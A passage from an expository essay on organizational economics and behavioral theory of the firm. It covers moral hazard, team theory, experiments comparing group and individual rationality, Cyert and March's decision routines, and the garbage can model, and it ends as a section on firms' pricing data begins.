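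The loss disappears if the agent doesn't mind risk, because the principal can then in effect rent out the business for a fixed fee and let the agent keep all the output. James Mirrlees found another exception in 1975. If luck follows a bell curve, an extremely bad result is overwhelming evidence of low effort, so a drastic penalty that almost never applies can bring the surplus arbitrarily close to the ideal. Holmström considers this extremely unrealistic.

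The Mirrlees scheme depends on the agent choosing effort only once. A salesperson who can see the month's results build up would game any such threshold. If the firm pays a bonus for reaching a monthly target, a salesperson who has already reached it, or who is far short near the end of the month, may delay sales until the next month. The firm would then act inconsistently, pursuing a customer on the 10th and putting off an identical one on the 30th. Paying a constant share of sales avoids this because each dollar of sales earns the same commission. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that such a linear scheme can be best when agents adjust their effort as they go.

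### Teams that share what they produce

It is often impossible to separate one worker's output from another's. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked whether a group that divides everything it produces among its members can get them all to work efficiently. If member i receives sᵢ(x) when total output is x, these payments must add up to x (Border, *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes). For members to work efficiently, each must receive the whole dollar when they produce one more dollar's worth. But the group cannot tell who produced it, so it would have to pay every member a dollar when it has only one extra dollar to divide.

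Suppose output is the sum of the members' efforts, and an effort of e costs each person e²/2. Total surplus, which is output minus effort costs, is highest when everyone chooses an effort of 1. If n partners share output equally, each chooses an effort of only 1/n, even without uncertainty or risk aversion, because each receives 1/n of any extra output. Two partners then produce a surplus of 3/4 out of a possible 1, and ten produce 0.95 out of a possible 5.

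An outsider can solve the problem by taking money away when the team falls short. Suppose the two partners receive 1 each if output reaches 2, and the outsider keeps everything if it doesn't. A partner who expects the other to work gains 1 − 1/2 by working and nothing by idling, so both work. Partners who made the same threat against themselves would be tempted to share the money anyway. Holmström inferred that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships. Rasmusen's *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (1987) showed that risk-averse partners can sometimes manage without an outsider by agreeing to a "massacre contract", which punishes all but one of them when output is low.

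A partnership that splits output equally among n partners acts consistently, as if output were worth 1/n of its real value, though the partners would choose differently if they could bind themselves. But a firm made up of teams of different sizes is inconsistent. Members of a two-person team work until the marginal cost of effort reaches 1/2 of the value it produces, while members of a ten-person team stop at 1/10. Unlike in the case of the two managers, no hidden burden of risk offsets this difference. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* attributes two-thirds of the inefficiency of a copper mine's team bonus system to incentive problems and free riding.

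Under the outsider's contract, both partners may work fully or both may do nothing, depending on what they expect of each other. If each expects the other to do nothing, reaching the target alone would cost 2 and earn 1, so neither works. A single agent who preferred full work would choose it.

### Jobs with several parts

Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. A teacher on a fixed salary may willingly work 40 hours a week and not mind how the hours are divided. If the school asks for 25 hours on basic skills and 15 on curiosity and writing, the teacher will comply. Any bonus for test scores, however small, makes an hour on basic skills pay better than an hour on anything else, so the teacher spends all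 their time on basic skills. The school may therefore do best to pay no bonus, even though test scores are objective and the teacher would respond strongly to one.

The measure may also be faulty. Suppose a bank can count new accounts but cannot tell real ones from fake ones. A real account is worth 1 to the bank and a fake one nothing. An employee's effort cost is e²/2 for opening e real accounts, and the same again for opening e fake ones. An employee who receives α per account opens α of each kind, and the total surplus is α − α². If the bank pays 1 per account, the full value of a real one, the surplus is zero. The best rate is 1/2, which yields a surplus of 1/4, half of what would be possible if the bank could tell the accounts apart. Even at that rate, half the accounts are fake. Holmström cites Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without their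 customers' knowledge.

A firm that rewards the same measure throughout will pursue it consistently, though the measure may differ from the firm's actual goal. However, what a firm can measure varies from job to job, and the best incentives vary with it. Holmström and Milgrom point to chains in which franchisees, who own their stores, have strong incentives to sell, while salaried managers of identical company-owned stores have none. They explain that strong sales incentives do little harm when a franchisee would bear the loss in the store's future value from neglecting it, whereas a salaried manager on commission might let the store run down. The chain will therefore compete harder for customers at its franchised stores than at identical company-owned ones.

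In their model of job design, a firm that can divide tasks between two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one, with strong incentives, and the rest to the other, with weak ones. A sensible owner might therefore create a sales department that cares only about volume and a quality department that seems indifferent to it. Fixed rules can also replace incentives. A firm that cannot measure what an employee achieves has more reason to insist on office hours and forbid outside work, and Holmström argues that many of the bureaucratic rules people complain about serve this purpose.

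### Lobbying inside the firm

Before becoming an academic, Holmström worked as a planner for Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with between 20 and 30 factories. The company had a mathematical model with thousands of variables, meant to find the best investments for all the factories together. If it had worked, Ahlstrom would have come close to being a literal optimizer. But the data had to come from the factories, whose managers wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. Holmström gave up on the model and proposed charging the factories for capital at a price set partly by something like a market. That failed too, and Holmström now thinks that bringing the market inside the firm is generally misguided, because strong financial incentives do too much damage when they are based on poor measures.

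Milgrom and Roberts call the losses from this kind of maneuvering influence costs. They include the time people spend trying to sway decisions for their own benefit, the bad decisions that result when they succeed, and the losses from whatever the organization does to discourage such attempts. These costs arise because someone at the center has the power to decide matters such as budgets, and managers can influence those decisions by arguing.

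So a firm can do better by not listening to its managers' arguments. Suppose a head office can fund a project in one of two divisions, and choosing the better one would add $1 million on average. If managers can influence the decision, each division spends $700,000 worth of their time on making its case. Together they spend $1.4 million, more than the better choice adds, so the head office would do better to let the divisions take turns. An outsider would then see a company that knowingly funds the weaker project in some years, and would correctly conclude that its spending doesn't fit a single standard of return. Powell's *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* formalizes the argument that rigid practices that look inefficient can be the best response to lobbying. Promotion by seniority is a familiar example.

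The head office will be tempted to break such a rule whenever a division has an unusually good case, and once managers expect exceptions, they will start lobbying again. The rule may also discourage managers from learning anything useful, because they have little reason to investigate a project carefully if their findings can never affect the budget. Laux notes that economists usually treat attempts at influence as pure waste, and analyzes a firm that has to balance the best use of information against managers' incentives to gather it.

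Influence costs may also explain why successful companies change so slowly. *Influence Costs, Structural Inertia, and Organizational Change* (Schaefer, 1998) models a firm in which a reorganization sets off more costly lobbying when the firm's prospects are good. The firm may therefore reject a change in a good year that it would accept if its survival were at stake, even if the change would be just as useful in both cases.

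### Members who share one goal

Differences in information can keep a firm from acting coherently even when its members have no conflicts of interest. The economist Jacob Marschak began his study of organizations in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) with an especially simple kind, the team. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different things and may have different information. Because their interests are the same, nobody shirks, lobbies or cheats. The theory, which Marschak and Radner developed in *Economic Theory of Teams*, covers who should know what and what each member should do with that knowledge.

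Suppose a company has two factories and one customer, who will pay $5 million for a single machine. Building it costs $2 million at a factory with spare capacity and $6 million at one without. Each factory has spare capacity half the time, independently of the other, and each manager knows only whether their own factory has it. If the managers could talk, they would have one factory with spare capacity build the machine, or build nothing if both were busy. The company would make $3 million three-quarters of the time, or $2.25 million on average.

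If the managers cannot talk, the best plan is for each to build the machine whenever their factory has spare capacity. A quarter of the time both do, and the company makes two machines for one customer and earns only $1 million. Its average profit under this plan is $1.75 million. Leaving the job to one factory would avoid the duplication but bring in an average of only $1.5 million, because the company would miss orders that the other factory could have filled. A message from one factory to the other would prevent both the duplication and the missed orders, but would be worth sending only if it cost less than $500,000.

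When two factories in a company build the same machine for one customer, the company seems to be working against itself, even though both managers want only profit and follow the best rules available. Whether the company is coherent depends on what counts as its choice. It chooses its rules as an expected-utility maximizer would under the same limits on communication, but those rules can lead to actions on a particular day that would make no sense for a single person who knew everything its managers knew between them. The same may be true of the firm whose sales office plans for a boom while its factory plans for a slump, if the two have seen different evidence and sharing it would cost more than it was worth.

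Dispersed information doesn't necessarily do more harm in a larger organization. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) studies a team in which a central manager allocates resources to many production processes, each with its own local manager. It compares a team in which only the center has full information with one in which everyone does. Local managers can do worse when they don't know how much others will need. But if there are many processes and the shocks to them are independent, the shocks largely cancel out, and each manager can predict fairly well how scarce resources will be. A shock that hits every process doesn't cancel out, so local managers who haven't heard about it will all misjudge scarcity in the same direction.

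*Communication and Influence* extends the team model to any number of people, each of whom chooses how much effort to put into communicating. In this model, how much a person's information affects everyone's decisions depends on their position in the network, in a way closely related to the method Google has used to rank web pages. An organization may therefore give much more weight to one member's knowledge than to another's, regardless of their formal ranks and even if both are equally well informed.

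## Experiments and household data comparing groups with individuals

Theorems and models show how a group can act incoherently, but not how often real groups do. To find out, researchers have given groups and individuals the same choices. Individuals are often incoherent themselves. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which about 300 people each made 75 decisions about lotteries. Only 53 of the participants behaved as expected-utility maximizers throughout. A group that violates the expected-utility axioms may therefore be behaving as its members would individually.

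### Groups in games

Groups usually come closer than individuals to what game theory predicts for rational, selfish players. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reaches this conclusion from a review of 25 years of experiments, and *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reaches the same conclusion.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum with a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. If both cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would accept. Individual proposers instead offer about 40 percent on average. Charness and Sutter report in *Suggested further reading*, an annotated list of experiments, that groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves than individuals did.

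In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Groups betray more often than individuals. Kugler and colleagues give several possible reasons: members encourage one another's self-interest, expect the other side to be greedy, and don't have to answer personally for the choice. In an experiment by Morgan and Tindale, a single member who wanted to betray the other side got the whole group to do so more than half the time.

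There are exceptions. In *Teams Punish Less* (2013), teams contributed more than individuals to a shared fund and spent less on punishing others.

Selfishness is also different from coherence. A proposer who always offers half can be as consistent as one who always offers a penny, so most of these results concern what groups want. The finding that a group's generosity can depend on how its members communicate bears more directly on coherence. In an experiment by Kocher and Sutter, groups acting as employers offered lower wages than individuals did when the members typed messages to each other, but not when they talked face to face. A company whose teams communicate in different ways might therefore apply different values to the same decision.

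### Tests of expected utility

In a common-ratio test, people choose between a sure sum and a good chance of a larger one, then face the same choice with both probabilities divided by four. The independence axiom implies that anyone who prefers the sure sum should still prefer the smaller prize in the second choice, but many people switch to the larger one. Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals*, gave such choices to pairs and found a pattern of inconsistency very close to that of individuals. Bateman and Munro (2005) found much the same with households.

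In *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) used groups of three to separate the effects of voting from those of discussion. Their 156 students first chose alone. Some then chose alone again, while others met in groups that decided by majority vote or unanimous agreement. Besides common-ratio choices, the students faced versions of Allais's problem and a test of whether they could identify the better of two lotteries. In one example, lottery A paid €35 with a probability of 20 percent, €30 with 5 percent and €5 with 15 percent. Lottery B paid €35 with 25 percent, €10 with 10 percent and €5 with 5 percent. B is better for anyone who prefers more money to less, but A can look more attractive because two of its three prizes are large.

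The table gives the percentage of choices of each kind, before and after the groups met.

| | Alone, then alone again | Alone, then majority vote | Alone, then unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the better lottery | 43 → 49 | 43 → 64 | 32 → 49 |
| Made the usual common-ratio switch | 39 → 39 | 39 → 56 | 45 → 59 |
| Chose consistently in Allais's problem | 55 → 65 | 49 → 52 | 47 → 65 |

Groups improved at identifying the better lottery only if someone pointed out why it was better, which happened in nearly 40 percent of them. Members of those groups kept choosing well when they were alone again. Nobody could offer a comparable proof in the common-ratio test, where groups were less consistent than people choosing alone. In Allais's problem, groups were no more consistent than students who never met.

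Voting explains most of the inconsistency in the common-ratio test. Suppose one member always takes the safer option, another always takes the riskier one, and a third switches from safer to riskier when the probabilities change. The safer option wins by two to one before the change and loses by two to one afterwards, so the group switches even though two of its three members are consistent. When Baillon and colleagues simulated majority votes from the choices members had made alone, the simulated groups were inconsistent about as often as the real ones. A group can switch in this way only if at least one member does, whereas a majority cycle can arise even when every member is consistent.

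Discussion also seems to make beliefs more coherent. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Choosing the second is incoherent because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but about 85 percent of individuals choose it, according to Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012). Groups of two and three make the mistake less often.

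Groups do worse than individuals on some other tests. Kugler and colleagues describe a hiring exercise in which adding an inferior candidate could reverse people's preference between two others, and this affected groups more than individuals. Groups were also more willing to put more money into a failing project.

A group can be more effective than an individual without being more consistent. Bettina Rockenbach, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Barbara Mathauschek found in 2007 that teams chose lotteries with higher expected winnings and lower total risk than individuals did, but broke the axioms of expected utility about as often. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One*, had groups and individuals set monetary policy for a simulated economy. The groups decided no more slowly than the individuals, and Kugler and colleagues report that the groups also made better decisions.

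Few experiments have tested whether a group's choices fit any single ranking, which is a weaker requirement than expected utility. Cai (2025), in *Collective Rationality*, registered such a test with a planned sample of 320 people. Participants would divide points between two accounts 25 times alone and 25 times in groups of three or five, with a different exchange rate each time. The measure depends on how much of the budget must be treated as wasted for all 25 choices to fit one ranking. The registration gives no results.

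### Choices over time

Jackson and Yariv, who proved that groups whose members differ in patience tend to be time-inconsistent, also ran an experiment on how people choose for such groups. Sixty people acted as planners in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers controlled the members' patience by using tokens of different colors for payments at different dates, with tokens for later dates worth less cash.

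In one case, a planner could give two group members 105 tokens each now or 160 each a period later. A third member's payoff was the same either way. The two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, so the earlier payment was worth 210 to them together and the later one 32 + 144 = 176. When both payments were delayed by another period, the earlier one was worth about 116 and the later one about 136. A planner who wanted the largest total would therefore choose the earlier payment when it was immediate, but switch to the later one when both were delayed.

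Three-quarters of the planners showed this kind of present bias across three such pairs of choices, and only one of the 60 was time consistent. About one in eight people choosing at random would be consistent in all three pairs, so the inconsistency was systematic. Majority cycles were also common, especially in further sessions where people voted on the payments.

Most planners seem to have had the stable aim of raising the total payoff without making payoffs too unequal. The results show that people make inconsistent plans when they try to balance the interests of patient and impatient members. Because each planner was one person and nobody had to wait for anything, the experiment doesn't test whether real groups later go back on their decisions.

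Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, studied real delays with 425 female community health workers in Pakistan. The workers divided household visits, a normal part of their job, between two days a week apart. They made this choice both alone and in randomly formed pairs, first a week before the earlier day and again on that day. When the earlier day came, individuals gave it about 9 percent fewer visits than they had in advance, and pairs gave it 13 percent fewer. A pair's present bias depended mostly on its more present-biased member. Since individuals also put work off, only the extra 4 percentage points suggest an effect of deciding together, and the paper gives no margin of error for that difference.

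Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, found the opposite in a laboratory. Individuals were impatient and inconsistent, while groups made patient and highly consistent choices. Group members told each other how they intended to vote before voting, a procedure the researchers designed to help them converge. How a group decides may therefore matter more than the fact that it is a group.

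### Couples and people who live alone

Couples have years to learn how to decide together, so they resemble a lasting organization more closely than strangers in a laboratory do. People who live alone are a natural comparison group.

If a household acts on one stable set of preferences, its spending must satisfy a symmetry condition. Suppose the price of a bottle of wine rises slightly and the household receives just enough extra money to be as well off as before. The number of extra bus tickets it buys must equal the number of extra bottles of wine it would buy if the price of a bus ticket rose by the same amount and it were compensated in the same way. Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori tested this condition in 1998 using Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected it for couples but not for single people. What couples bought also depended on which partner had the income,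 which shouldn't matter if the household is one decision-maker with one budget.

Browning and Chiappori then tested a model in which each partner has stable preferences and the couple always chooses a plan that can't be improved for one partner without making the other worse off. In this model, prices and incomes can change how much weight each partner's preferences carry. The data didn't reject the model. A couple may therefore choose efficiently on a given day and still not act like one person, because the balance of power between the partners shifts.

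Couples can also disagree about saving. Jackson and Yariv cite another study by Browning, which estimated that the wife of a 65-year-old Canadian man could expect to live about 50 percent longer than her husband, and so had more reason to save. In 2014, Abi Adams, Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Ewout Verriest examined households' spending over time and found that behavior that looks time-inconsistent for a single decision-maker can fit a model of two partners who each discount the future at a constant rate and renegotiate as they go. A model with two sets of preferences can explain more patterns than a model with one, so this fit does not prove that couples renegotiate.

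### Foreign-policy choices

Leaders usually make foreign policy with advisers, who might correct their mistakes. Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues tested this in 2022 with large online experiments on biases that can make people more hawkish. These include taking bigger gambles to avoid losses than to make gains, assuming that an adversary's harmful actions were intentional, and thinking less of a peace proposal because the other side made it. The groups had either similar or diverse members, and either had a leader or decided as equals. None of these arrangements reduced the biases, according to Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022).

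Some of these biases threaten coherence as well as peace. A government that took the riskier option when a briefing described an operation's outcomes as deaths, but the safer one when it described the same outcomes as survivors, would have no single set of values over those outcomes. Distrust of an adversary's proposal is harder to classify, because the proposal's source may be evidence about its terms. The participants were not officials, who have more experience and more at stake.

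### From small groups to firms and states

Members of most laboratory groups share the same payoff, as in Marschak's teams, but they usually also have the same information, which members of Marschak's teams need not. The experiments can isolate the effects of voting and discussion, but they leave out hidden effort, lobbying for budgets and knowledge scattered across departments. They also leave out many of the remedies available to a firm, which can keep records of past decisions, hire specialists to check them and write rules that bind its managers for years. The groups in Baillon and colleagues' experiment spent only about seven minutes longer on it than people working alone.

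A person's consistency on one task may be a weak guide to their consistency on another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) compared people's choices in a lottery experiment with their supermarket purchases and found little sign that those who were consistent in one were consistent in the other. An organization's consistency in lottery choices would be at least as weak a guide to how consistently it hires or invests.

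Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether groups take more risks than individuals, and the answer may depend on how many people have to agree. In the model in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), adding members makes an organization more cautious if everyone must approve a project, and bolder if one approval is enough. If each member independently has a 70 percent chance of approving a risky project, three members will all approve it 34 percent of the time, and ten members only 3 percent. If one approval is enough, a group of three will accept the project 97 percent of the time. A company that required ten signatures in one division and one in another would treat identical risks differently, even if all its employees were equally willing to take them.

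## Observation of how firms reach decisions

The groups in those experiments had no departments, budgets or past decisions to constrain them. In the 1950s, researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology began to study how firms, which have all three, reach decisions. Their best-known book is *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March.

Cyert and March built on the ideas of their colleague Herbert Simon, who thought that people lack the time and computing power to find the best possible option. He said they satisfice instead, considering options one after another and taking the first that is good enough. The minimum result they consider good enough is called their aspiration level. Someone selling a house might set the level at $15,000 and accept the first offer that reaches it. In this tradition, which Augier (2009) describes in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie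 School*, a firm has several goals that managers cannot measure on one scale, an aspiration level for each, and rules of thumb for reaching them.

### The firm as a coalition

Cyert and March wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not" (quoted in Gibbons, 2019, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*). They saw the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who want different things and stay only if they get enough of what they want.

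Cyert and March noticed that many of the payments a firm's coalition makes to its members are promises about policy. If all the payments were in money, the members could agree to earn as much as possible and argue only about the shares. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. Such a promise determines what the school will aim at as well as who benefits. After years of these bargains, a firm may have a list of goals that nobody has checked for consistency.

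Cyert and March described four mechanisms that let a firm keep going anyway. One is that it settles conflicts only in part. It gives each department its own goal, such as steady production or satisfied customers, asks only for an acceptable level of each, and attends to the goals one at a time. Suppose a manufacturer's customers complain in the spring, so it spends $50,000 on overtime to prevent 100 late deliveries. In the fall its managers worry about costs, so they cut overtime by $20,000 and accept 100 more late deliveries. If the firm had done neither, it would have had the same number of late deliveries and $30,000 more.

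Firms also avoid uncertainty where they can. Managers react to last month's sales instead of forecasting next year's, and they make the future more predictable through long-term contracts, fixed budgets and industry-wide pricing conventions. Such a firm may never form the probabilities used in expected utility theory, though it could still act as if it had them.

The managers Cyert and March studied looked for improvements when they had a problem, usually a missed target. A firm that maximized profit would look whenever the expected gain exceeded the cost of looking. The managers also started close to the symptom and stopped at the first acceptable answer. If coat sales fell short, for example, they would try another coat promotion before asking whether to give the space to shoes.

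The fourth mechanism is learning, which includes changing the targets themselves. Cyert and March wrote the new target as a weighted average,

Gₜ = a₁Gₜ₋₁ + a₂Eₜ₋₁ + a₃Cₜ₋₁,

where G is the target, E is the firm's own result, C is the result of comparable firms, and the weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a firm that aimed for a return of 10 percent, earned 6 percent and saw its rivals earn 8 percent would next aim for 8.4 percent. If it then earned 8 percent, it would start searching for improvements, while an identical firm with a target of 7 percent would carry on as before.

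### Inside the firms

Cyert and March followed four decisions as firms made them: whether to speed up the renovation of old equipment, where to house a department, which consultants to hire and which data-processing system to buy. Managers asked whether the money was available and whether the proposal was clearly better than current practice. They seldom compared what the same dollar would earn in different uses. A firm that decides this way can easily fund a mediocre project in a department with money to spare and miss a much better one elsewhere.

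The managers' estimates of costs and benefits also tended to follow their hopes and their departments' bargaining needs. Cyert and March expected people who receive slanted estimates to correct for the slant, which could keep it from distorting the final decision. They and William Starbuck tested this in a laboratory experiment. According to *Garbage Can in the Lab* (Knudsen, Warglien and Yi, 2012), the experiment showed that individuals' biased estimates do not always carry through to the organization.

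Four decisions are too few to show how common any of this is. For a sharper test, Cyert and March studied one department of a large store and wrote its pricing rules as a computer program. For ordinary goods, the program divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $9 would sell for $14.95. Other rules covered sales and markdowns. Cyert and March compared the program's prices with samples of the department's actual prices. The program predicted 188 of 197 ordinary prices to the penny, 56 of 58 sale prices and 140 of 159 markdowns.

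The department was therefore very consistent, in that it gave goods with the same cost the same price. But those prices may not have maximized profit, since the main rule does not depend on how much customers want an item. A margin of 40 percent maximizes profit on an item if a 1 percent rise in its price always reduces sales by 2.5 percent. If customers respond less to the price of gloves than to the price of coats, the store should take a larger margin on gloves. The program's success shows that the department followed a routine, but it does not show that the routine was bad or explain why the store had settled on 40 percent. Pricing data would be needed to measure how much profit firms lose through such rules.

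Cyert and March also modeled a market with two firms that follow rules of this kind. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* found its results consistent with five of eight known regularities of markets with few sellers and partly consistent with two more, though matching broad patterns is a much easier test than predicting a price to the penny.

### The garbage can

Cyert and March's managers at least know what their targets are. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, considered organizations without clear targets, which they called organized anarchies. Preferences in these organizations are vague and inconsistent, members do not understand how the organization's processes work, and people drift in and out of decisions. Cohen, March and Olsen had universities especially in mind, but thought almost every organization is like this some of the time.

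In their account, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice arrive separately, and the decision depends on which of them happen to meet. Each occasion is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. Solutions often come before problems. Levine, in *In Defense of Institutions as "Garbage Cans"*, imagines a professor who consistently argues for creating a new position, perhaps as the answer to falling enrollment one year and to a poor ranking the next.

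The computer model is simpler than this description. It has ten participants, ten choices and twenty problems, and runs for twenty periods. One choice and two problems arrive in each of the first ten periods. Every problem attaches to whichever available choice is closest to completion, and every participant puts effort into whichever choice is closest to completion. The organization makes a choice once the effort spent on it is enough to solve all the problems then attached to it.

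Suppose a university committee has to appoint a dean, and three problems have become attached to the appointment: low pay, a shortage of laboratories and a quarrel over admissions. Each problem requires 2.2 units of effort, so the appointment requires 6.6, and the committee has spent 4. A decision about a new building then comes up, with no problems attached to it. In the model, each problem moves to the decision closest to completion, counting only the effort required by the other problems attached to that decision. For each of the three, the other two require 4.4 units, so the appointment is 0.4 units short, while the building decision is not short at all. All three problems therefore move to the building decision, and the committee can appoint the dean immediately without having solved any of them.

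Cohen and colleagues call this decision by flight. In a decision by oversight, the organization makes a choice before any problem has attached to it. Only a decision by resolution solves a problem. The table gives the percentage of choices made by resolution, broken down by how hard the problems were and which choices they could attach to.

| Effort that the problems required | Any problem, any choice | Important problems had more choices open to them | Each problem had one choice |
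|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of the effort available | 38 | 61 | 65 |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 27 | 60 |
| All of it | 35 | 23 | 50 |

On average, the simulated organizations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Important choices were more likely than unimportant ones to be made without solving any problems. Lack of effort cannot fully explain this, since 45 percent of choices solved no problems even when the organization had three times the effort it needed.

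In this model, what an organization does about a problem depends heavily on what else was under consideration when the problem came up. Two universities with the same staff and the same problems could make different decisions because one discussed a building in March and the other in May. It would be hard to find one set of values behind such choices. Cohen and colleagues agree that the process looks pathological by the usual standards of rational choice, but they consider those standards inappropriate where goals are unclear, and point out that the process at least lets organizations make decisions.

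Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and found that its participants move in lockstep, because everyone who is free to work on the same choices follows the same rule with the same information. But the theory is about people who wander in and out unpredictably, so Bendor and colleagues concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible. The simulated percentages are therefore poor evidence about universities.

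Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, replied that the critics' plan for rescuing the theory was alien to its spirit. Two of the critics, Bendor and Shotts, went on to build their own models. In *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (2012), they let participants make random errors and found that behavior could be chaotic in the short run but followed predictable patterns overall. Those patterns depended on how much participants' preferences conflicted, what they paid attention to and how often they made mistakes.

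Knudsen and colleagues replaced the simulated participants with people. They ran 16 groups of four through ten rounds each, with eight choices and 16 problems in every round. Each person decided where to put their effort without knowing what the others would do. Every member's chance of a prize rose with the number of problems the group solved, so they had no conflict of interest.

The groups solved an average of 2.98 problems per round, slightly more than the 2.64 that simulated participants solved under the original rule. They made 62 percent of their choices by flight or oversight, and they did not improve over the ten rounds. People followed the original rule in 57 percent of their decisions, and in 34 percent they did the opposite and worked on the choice furthest from completion. In a simulation by Knudsen and colleagues, participants that picked choices at random solved 6.04 problems,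 about twice as many as the people did. The experiment used difficult problems and let everyone work on everything, so random choice might not do so well under other conditions.

### Targets and risk in company records

Records covering many firms and years allow a broader test of Cyert and March's claims about targets. Greve (2003) revisited their theory in a book on how firms respond to their own performance. In a 1998 study, Greve examined when American radio stations changed their format, for example from rock to country, which is risky because a station may lose its existing listeners. Greve estimated each station's target from its own past results and those of its competitors. Stations became less likely to change format as their audience share rose, and the likelihood fell more steeply once they were above target. A 2003 study of Japanese shipbuilders similarly found that those below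 target spent more on research and were more willing to launch new products.

Such behavior can make a firm inconsistent. Suppose two divisions each expect to earn $10 million this year. Last year the first earned $12 million and the second $8 million, and each uses last year's result as its target. Both are offered a gamble with equal chances of earning $13 million or $6 million, which would lower expected earnings by $500,000. The first division accepts because it has no other way to reach its target, and the second declines because it already expects to beat its own. No single set of values over money fits both decisions, because the divisions face the same amounts.

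The records are less clear than this example. A station that wanted only profit would also be more likely to drop a format that was losing listeners, since the losses are evidence that the format is bad. The profit motive is a weaker explanation for the bend at the target. But researchers cannot observe a firm's target, so they estimate it from the firm's past performance and that of its rivals. They often try different weights for the two and keep those that fit best, which makes a bend easier to find.

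Poor results do not always encourage risk-taking. Pino Audia and Greve reported in 2006 that small shipbuilders became less likely to expand their factories when their performance fell below target, while large ones did not become more cautious. A small firm may be closer to bankruptcy, so a failed expansion could put it out of business.

Studies of firms with several goals test sequential attention directly. Greve (2008) tracked the profitability and size of Norwegian insurance companies. Companies smaller than they aimed to be tried to grow, and more so when their profitability was satisfactory. Cyert and March would predict this order if profit came first. It also means that how much a company would give up to grow depended on whether it had already met its profit target.

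Airlines may face a sharper conflict, because the cheapest fleet is not necessarily the safest. In *Safe or Profitable?* (2019), Vibha Gaba and Greve studied airlines' fleet decisions and argued that managers facing conflicting goals give priority to the one that seems more important for the company's survival. An airline that always put safety first, however small the gain and however large the cost, would have a consistent ranking, though it would violate the continuity axiom. If the priority instead shifted back and forth with the latest results, the airline would trade safety against profit at a rate that changed from year to year.

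### Whether scarce attention explains these findings

Managers' attention is limited, so stopping at "good enough" may be the best they can do. Suppose someone is selling a house, each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000, and waiting for another offer costs $2,000. If the lowest price the seller will accept is R thousand dollars, the expected gain from one more offer is (200 − R)²/200 thousand dollars. This equals the cost of waiting when R is 180. A seller who accepts the first offer of at least $180,000 is satisficing and also maximizing expected profit.

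Attending to goals one at a time can be defended in the same way. The manufacturer that lost $30,000 by treating late deliveries differently in spring and fall was right to do so if the meetings needed for its departments to agree on a price for lateness would have cost $40,000. Gibbons argues more generally that economists should try to understand odd-looking organizations as second-best solutions where contracts are incomplete and interests conflict. The costs of lobbying are one reason a rigid rule may be best. Like Marschak and Radner's teams, such a firm could choose its rules coherently even though the resulting actions don't fit together.

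Decisions that look disorderly can be effective. *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process* (2021) contrasts American policymaking in the 1960s and 1970s, which seemed chaotic but produced a historic record of legislation, with the more orderly and hierarchical policymaking of the early 2000s, when little passed.

The argument from scarce attention accounts well for the store's pricing rule, the narrow searches and at least some of the turn-taking. It accounts less well for the garbage can experiment, where people with a fixed amount of effort solved half as many problems as they would have by allocating it at random. Scarcity explains why they couldn't solve every problem, but not this shortfall. Knudsen and colleagues learned from interviews that participants in unsuccessful groups confused one another by changing their approach, so these groups seem to have had trouble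 coordinating.

Moving targets are also hard to explain as a way of saving attention. The house seller's threshold depends on the offers still to come and the cost of waiting for them. It should not change because the seller made a large profit on a previous house, unless that profit helps predict the next offers. A firm's past results often do help predict its prospects, which would justify some adjustment. But they would not obviously justify a sudden change in the firm's willingness to take risks when its performance crosses last year's result or its rivals' average. Managers who keep their jobs or earn bonuses by beating those figures would have a reason to behave that way, however much time they had to think.

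## Pricing, forecasting and investment data from firms

The department store that Cyert and March studied set almost all its prices by one rule, but they could not tell from their data how much profit the store lost by following it. Economists now have records of how customers respond to different prices, so they can estimate a firm's most profitable choice and compare it with what the firm did. If the two differ, the firm earned less than it could have. It may still have been consistent, because one mistaken belief can lead a firm with one set of values to make the same mistake everywhere.

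### One price in many stores

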